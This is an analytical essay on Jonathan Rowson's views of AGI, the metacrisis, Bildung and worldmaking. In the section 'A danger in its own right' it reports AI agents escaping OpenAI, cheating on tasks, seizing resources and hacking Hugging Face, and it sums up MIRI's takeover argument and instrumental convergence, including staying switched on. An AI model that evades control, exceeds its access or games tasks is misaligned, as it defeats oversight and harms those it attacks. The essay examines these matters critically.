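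Rowson's own comment on AI in that post is about democracy. He writes that recent stories about AI's existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future) strengthened people's sense that the future was closing without their democratic consent. He borrows Martin Heidegger's idea that people are "thrown" into worlds they did not choose. This complaint would hold even if AI turned out to be safe, because a company could build a harmless machine that changed everyone's working life without giving them a vote.

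In the same post, Rowson says Europe will find it a major challenge to overcome its military and technological dependence on the United States. He thinks it will have to become powerful in several ways fairly fast. He does not say it should build its own advanced AI. Still, a wish to catch up quickly is what would bring a third laboratory into the race. He does not discuss how Europe could gain power without adding to the rivalry.

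### The wrong goal

Rowson wrote about AI at length in "Can Intelligence Explode?", an essay on existential risk, and summarised parts of it in *AGI*, a post of 17 September 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He sees a tragic irony in the attempt to build AGI, because people's safety depends on teaching AI systems to choose the right goals, yet people have chosen the wrong goal for AI.

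Rowson calls AGI a moving target, philosophically incoherent and extremely risky. It also seems to him the wrong priority, because it is unclear which of the world's major problems come from a lack of general intelligence. He allows that medicine might be an exception, but otherwise points to delusion, greed, perverse incentives, warmongering, status-seeking and spiritual confusion as the causes. "To put it theologically," he writes, "the problem with Satan is not that he has a low IQ." He expects general intelligence, if there is such a thing, to amplify these faults more than it corrects them.

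The irony depends on using "goal" in two senses. Alignment engineers care about the machine's goals, while AGI is the companies' goal. A company could align its machine and still be wrong to pursue AGI.

Rowson could make a stronger argument. Aligning a machine means making it serve human interests and values. If people persistently misvalue reality, as Rowson's definition of the metacrisis says they do, then a machine that learned their values accurately would learn the mistake too. For example, if a company valued a forest only for its timber, a machine aligned with the company would help it fell the trees. Rowson comes close to this argument when he ridicules the idea of relying on technology companies for alignment and doubts whether the idea is even coherent. But he does not connect the remark to the metacrisis, so the reader has to complete the argument.

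His claim about priorities is open to question. It took intelligence to find the substitutes for CFCs that let the ozone layer begin to recover. A machine that discovered a cheap way to make fertiliser without natural gas would ease the kind of physical constraint that Thomas Homer-Dixon accused Rowson of neglecting, even if its owners had not changed spiritually. Rowson could reply that people would spend the savings on more growth. They might spend some of the savings that way, but economists would have to measure how much, and he offers no estimate. He is more persuasive about war, because if both sides have more intelligent machines, neither gains much from them and both can do more damage.

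### A danger in its own right

The September post also contains an argument that treats AI as more than an unusually bad case of a general problem. Rowson takes it largely from people who work on AI safety. He finds no compelling case for thinking that alignment can protect people across contexts and at scale, given how quickly AI systems change and how adept they are at getting around obstacles. He therefore sees the critical variable as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He finds it much harder to judge whether this is possible in principle, what it would look like or how fast it could go. If it is happening, and if nobody can trust alignment, he sees "a real and present danger to humanity from AI".

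Rowson drew a four-quadrant chart to help people locate their own view of the risk and named it "Ham and Eggs". The name is a joke about AI leaders, who by his account say they could have aligned AGI if they had AGI, and if they had alignment.

Rowson's evidence that AI systems already behave dangerously comes from events in the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access, and in July agents began hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, but in August the episode turned out to be much worse than that account implied.

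Rowson takes the Hugging Face incident as showing that instrumental convergence now happens in practice. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. Staying switched on, improving itself and gathering resources would usually help an AI achieve whatever it is trying to do.

The pseudonymous blogger Arepo (2026) disagrees. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* argues that the idea has been so murkily defined that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world, and criticises people who apply it to the Hugging Face attack. The objection has some force against Rowson. The incident shows that particular agents, after particular training, sought access they were not supposed to have, but one summer's events cannot establish Bostrom's claim, which covers a vast range of possible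 goals. Rowson's warning, however, requires only that some advanced systems behave this way and that their makers failed to prevent it. Arepo also fears that scenarios derived from instrumental convergence can justify warlike and nationalistic sentiment, in which case warnings about AI could speed up the race.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, goes further. In *The Problem* (August 2025), it argues that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if people built it with present methods. MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level, and expects systems at or above that level to pursue goals. Developers now train a system by rewarding its behaviour, which does not let them choose or check the goals it ends up with. MIRI thinks those goals will very likely be the wrong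 ones, and that a superintelligence could pursue them by taking what people need to live, without people being able to stop it.

MIRI's argument doesn't depend on the culture of the people who build the machine. If MIRI is right, a wise and peaceful society that built a superintelligence with the same methods, hoping to cure its sick, would probably all die too. A greedy and foolish society might come through unharmed if MIRI is wrong about the machine's goals. The common root that Rowson describes could help explain why people build such systems and find it hard to stop, but it has no bearing on what the systems would do once they existed.

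Rowson could reasonably reply that a wise society would not build one. This matters in the case of the two laboratories. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if at least one of them races, and that catastrophe takes 100 points from each. If B pauses, racing is now worth about −6 to A, while pausing is still worth 3. If B races, A faces the risk whatever it does, and gets about −9 by racing and −10 by pausing. Each laboratory now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds for any risk above about 1 per cent and below 100 per cent.

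In this version, no regulator has to fine the laboratories, but they do need to recognise the danger and trust each other. A change in how people see the world might help with both, though inspectors could also supply much of the trust. Informed people disagree about the risk, so a laboratory that puts it far below 1 per cent may have weighed the evidence differently from MIRI without being deluded in Rowson's sense.

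Rowson thinks citizens have to form a view on such questions anyway. He says in the September post that he is not "a tech guy", but felt a duty to understand AI, as he had with climate change a decade earlier. In his view, people cannot know everything and should sometimes defer to experts, but they should be able to say why they currently lean towards one side and what the other side would have to do or say to change their minds. He is less sure what Perspectiva should do. He writes that AI is clearly relevant to systems, souls and society, and asks his readers what a meaningful project on it might look like.

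## What Rowson proposes, and whether it suits the pace of AI

Rowson had a general answer to what Perspectiva should do long before he asked what it should do about AI. He thinks people have to learn their way out of the metacrisis, and he has described that learning in several ways, first as education and most recently as "worldmaking".

### Education, but not mainly in schools

In his premises for Perspectiva, Rowson says "the work" is to build a new ecosystem of civic, aesthetic and moral learning. He usually calls this Bildung, the German term for an education that forms the whole person. A girl can learn to calculate compound interest at school. With Bildung, she would also ask what money is for, and perhaps join a committee that has to spend some. The charity uses the word "realisation" for places where it tries out this kind of learning. Its festival in Dorset has that name, and it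 planned a course called Realisation 101 for 2023.

Rowson thinks the usual way of passing on a culture, in which older people teach younger ones how the world works, has broken down. The anthropologist Margaret Mead described "prefigurative" cultures, in which the past no longer guides people to the future. Rowson suspects that the young now see some things more clearly than their elders do, and mentions Greta Thunberg berating world leaders at the United Nations. A reader replied below the essay that Thunberg had shown strong commitment rather than clear perception. Both views have some merit when applied to AI. A fifteen-year-old may know better than her teachers what it is like to confide in a chatbot without knowing any better than they do whether anyone can control the next one.

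Rowson adapts five questions for this education from the philosopher of education Zak Stein. The applications to AI in the last column are not Rowson's.

| Challenge | Question, shortened | A possible application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | What is going on, and how do we know? | Can outsiders find out what an AI system did during a test? |
| Meaning | What really matters, and can people unite around it? | What would people do all day if machines did most paid work? |
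| Capability | Do we have what it takes to do what we must? | Could a government stop a company from training a dangerous system? |
| Legitimacy | Who gets to decide how society transforms? | Should a company's directors decide alone whether to build superintelligence? |
| Imagination | What does a path to a desirable world look and feel like? | What would a town with good uses for AI be like to live in? |

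Few people would object to any of these questions, but the premises include no way to tell, after ten years, whether the teaching had worked.

### The flip, the formation and the fun

Rowson gave a shorter version in *The Flip, the Formation, and the Fun* (2024), an interview with Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification. The interview's title lists the three things he wants Perspectiva to help bring about.

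The flip is a change in people's basic relationship to reality. Rowson takes the word from a book by Jeffrey Kripal, a historian of religion, who thinks consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world and not a by-product of matter. Rowson doesn't insist on this. He said on The Great Simplification that people who don't want to go that far can think of the flip as a new attitude or a new culture. For example, a farmer who has always used the river as a drain might come to feel that he owes it something. He wouldn't need a theory of consciousness to feel this, which helps Rowson's proposal because most people will never agree on one.

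The formation Rowson proposes is again Bildung. He does not expect it to reach everyone, but he hopes it will reach enough people to turn the economy from making people richer towards serving a civilisation that is learning to live within its ecological means. The farmer might study the river with his neighbours upstream and downstream, argue with them over who can take water in a dry year, and with practice get better at accepting it when he loses the argument.

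Rowson admits that he included the fun partly for the alliteration. It comes from a joke that the way to solve the planet's problems is to throw a better party. He thinks people in a "consumerist trance" and governments that win elections by promising growth need to see an attractive alternative in practice. The villages along the river might share tools and hold a summer festival, so that a life with fewer possessions looks like more than a sacrifice. Rowson also describes the third part as a new political economy, which would be hard to achieve through a better party alone.

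When Hagens asked what he was certain of, Rowson said he was 100 per cent sure that viable and desirable futures depend on the flip, a fundamental shift in people's relationship to reality. Without it, he thinks some kind of collapse or authoritarian dystopia is likely.

### One foot on the brake

To explain why people don't change when they badly need to, Rowson draws on the psychologists Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey, who study why people fail to make changes they sincerely want. Harvard Business Review's *The Real Reason People Won't Change* describes Helen, who was far behind on a project that she wanted to succeed. Three weeks after agreeing on a detailed plan to get it moving, she still had not launched her team. In a workshop with colleagues, she discovered that she also had an unacknowledged commitment to remaining a subordinate, which her delays served well.

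Kegan and Lahey call this structure an immunity to change. *Our Thinking*, from Lahey's consulting firm Minds at Work, compares it to driving with one foot on the gas and the other on the brake. The firm's remedy is a four-column map. People start with the improvement they want and work towards the assumption that keeps the hidden commitment in place. They can then test that assumption.

Rowson applies the idea to whole societies. In slides for a June 2023 talk at University College London, he puts the gas and the brake beside a complaint that governments have not heeded the reports that the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has published since 1990. "Where is the report on that?" he asks. In his Perspectiva essay on crisis words, he blames a "collective immunity to change" and says the central problem is not knowing how to change at scale.

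Applying the idea to a society is a large step, because Helen's conflicting motives were both her own. When a minister promises to cut emissions and an airline lobbies for a new runway, the conflicting motives belong to different people, who may understand their own perfectly well. The idea fits a single AI laboratory better. Its leaders may sincerely want to build AI safely and also want to build it first, because they assume that anyone who beat them would be more reckless. Kegan and Lahey's method would have them write that assumption down and look for a way to test it. But the wish to be first is hardly a hidden motive, since investors, at least, already know about it.

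### Worldmaking

In October 2026 Rowson named this kind of work "worldmaking". He defines it as a mainly practical inquiry into how people can change the surroundings and habits of thought that "curtail our sense of the possible". He wants people to develop their imaginations by doing things together, so that they can help one another become agents in what is unfolding rather than spectators as the world breaks down. He had said this on a video call and forgotten it. An AI system transcribed the call, and another speaker at the Berlin forum put his words on a slide. Rowson was pleased to find that he agreed with them.

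A world in this sense can be small. It contains more than one being, shapes how they act, and has a meaning open to interpretation and a boundary that can open and close. A chess club would qualify, as would an AI laboratory, so worldmaking is not good in itself.

Rowson ended his Berlin talk with the anthropologist David Graeber's line that the world is something people make and "could just as easily make differently". Rowson calls this both true and false. He accepts that people construct much of the social world and could construct a different one. The doubtful part is surely "just as easily". Which side of the road to drive on is almost purely a convention, yet Sweden needed years of preparation before it switched from left to right in 1967.

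Two weeks after Rowson's post, Kemp (2026) criticised Graeber's idea much more harshly. *Dark Imagination* argues that Graeber was "largely wrong" to see imagination as the main thing that shapes the world. Graeber and his mentor Marshall Sahlins had proposed that people believed in despotic gods first, and that human kings were imitations of them. Kemp replies that their examples come from farming peoples, most of them settled, whereas humans spent roughly their first 300,000 years as nomadic and egalitarian hunter-gatherers. The first clear signs of rulers appear alongside intensive agriculture, and only after the climate became warm and stable. On this account, people may have imagined rulers much earlier, but rulers could not stay in power without stored grain.

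Kemp's argument resembles Thomas Homer-Dixon's complaint that Rowson neglects physical constraints, and it has mixed implications for AI. Training an advanced system takes vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, however people imagine the future. These requirements make AI harder to wish away, but they also give governments data centres they can find and inspect.

### No policy on AI

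None of this is an AI policy. In the premises, the Hagens interview and the post on worldmaking, Rowson does not propose a licensing scheme, a limit on computing power or a treaty, so readers have to work out what his remedy would mean for AI.

The most useful clue to Rowson's proposal is "hyperagency", a word he borrows from two sociologists for the power to set the conditions of life and not merely to make choices within them. In his example, people with agency can improve a failing school, but people with hyperagency can create a new school system. His 2023 slides list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who have it, along with Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. Rowson wants to democratise this power. Voters would have hyperagency if they could decide which systems a company may train, whereas a customer who switches chatbots has only agency.

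Rowson does not say which institution would let them decide. He told The Great Simplification that there is no world government, so people have to act locally and coordinate what they do. This makes sense for rivers but is less promising for AI, because if one town refuses a data centre, it may just be built in the next, and the finished system will reach both.

### A hundred years, or one

Rowson did not design his remedy around a timetable for AI, so judging it by one means applying a test he did not set. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. It reports unanimous agreement that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. It puts the chance that AI will beat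 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Perspectiva, by contrast, calls itself a hundred-year project, and a child who started primary school in September 2026 will be only in her second year by the end of 2027.

The forecasters may be wrong. Before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and a forecast that has moved so far can move back. But they would have to be wrong by decades for the charity's timeline to fit. If they were off by ten years, such AI would still arrive in the middle of the period the charity calls transition, before the transformation that receives most of its effort.

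Rowson has said different things about how quickly worldviews change. In the premises he is thrilled by Kripal's suggestion that a shift "might happen quite quickly", though he allows that it may be gradual. A year later he told Hagens that such changes happen culturally and over a period of time, not in the way policy does. His slides draw parallels with slow historical changes, including the Axial Age, a period of religious and philosophical change that lasted about six centuries, and the Reformation, to which he gives two centuries.

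Rowson could save time by aiming at fewer people. He wants only a critical mass, and the people who decide how fast to build AI might be few enough to attend a single Perspectiva festival. A change of heart among them could matter within months. But the future would then depend on the inner lives of a few executives and officials, which is the concentration of power he wants to end.

Rowson acknowledges urgency most directly when he says that Europe must gain power "relatively fast". So he does not think everything can wait for a century of education, but he sets no date and names no measures for AI.

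There is a better reply in what Rowson told Hagens about chess. Strong players seldom calculate far ahead, he said, and he quoted a Russian grandmaster's remark that any line of more than four moves has a mistake in it. A player needs to see the position clearly and find the next move. By that standard, a hundred-year project is a direction rather than a plan, and a forecast for 2027 does not refute it. The forecast does make the next move urgent, and in September 2026 Rowson was still asking his readers what that move should be on AI.

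The slow work might also matter more after powerful AI arrives. Rowson likes a line from his colleague Ivo Mensch, a former Zen monk, that the challenge in an age of AI is "to make consciousness relevant". If machines do most of the research and paid work, people will need another account of what their lives are for, and the kind of education Rowson proposes could help them find one. This assumes that people survive the arrival of powerful AI, and Rowson fears they may not.

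### When agreement is the evidence

A lawsuit provides another outside test of whether shared understanding would be enough. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that month. They alleged that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then get less for their money.

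Rowson thinks the companies race because people lack a shared picture of the danger and the collective agency to act on it. Moloch makes much the same complaint in *If moloch were to go to therapy*. In this case, though, the subscribers treat the leaders' apparent agreement as grounds for suing them. The more openly rivals say that they see the danger the same way and intend to act on it, the more material a lawyer has to use against them.

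The two laboratories in the earlier example show how this could matter. Suppose both know that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if either of them races, and that each would still lose 100 points in a catastrophe. With no legal risk, pausing together is worth 3 points to each, and neither gains by breaking away. Now suppose a court would treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement and take 5 points from each. Pausing together is then worth −2 to each, while racing when the other pauses is worth about −1. Each therefore has a reason to break away, so both race despite understanding the danger, and they get about −4 each.

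The lawsuit's allegation is unproven, and a court may find that executives who say similar things in public have not agreed to anything. But if the legal risk is real, understanding alone would not remove it, and somebody would have to change the law or grant an exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks.

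Rowson might see competition law as part of the problem, a case of misvaluing built into an institution. A subscriber who gets a slower chatbot can claim a loss, but people who have never used one find it harder to have a lower risk of catastrophe counted as a benefit. Competition law also protects the public from companies that would present a cartel as a safety measure, however. A broad exemption would let a few firms decide together what everyone else may have, and Rowson's question about who gets to decide how society transforms is a good argument against granting one.

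It is also unclear how much antitrust law was keeping the companies from slowing down together. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. An executive can sincerely worry about antitrust and also be a little relieved to have a reason not to stop, which is the kind of double commitment Kegan and Lahey look for. The government could test this by granting the narrow waiver. If the companies then slowed down together, the law had been a real obstacle. If they carried on as before, Rowson's explanation would look stronger, but so would the simpler explanation that each company wanted to win.
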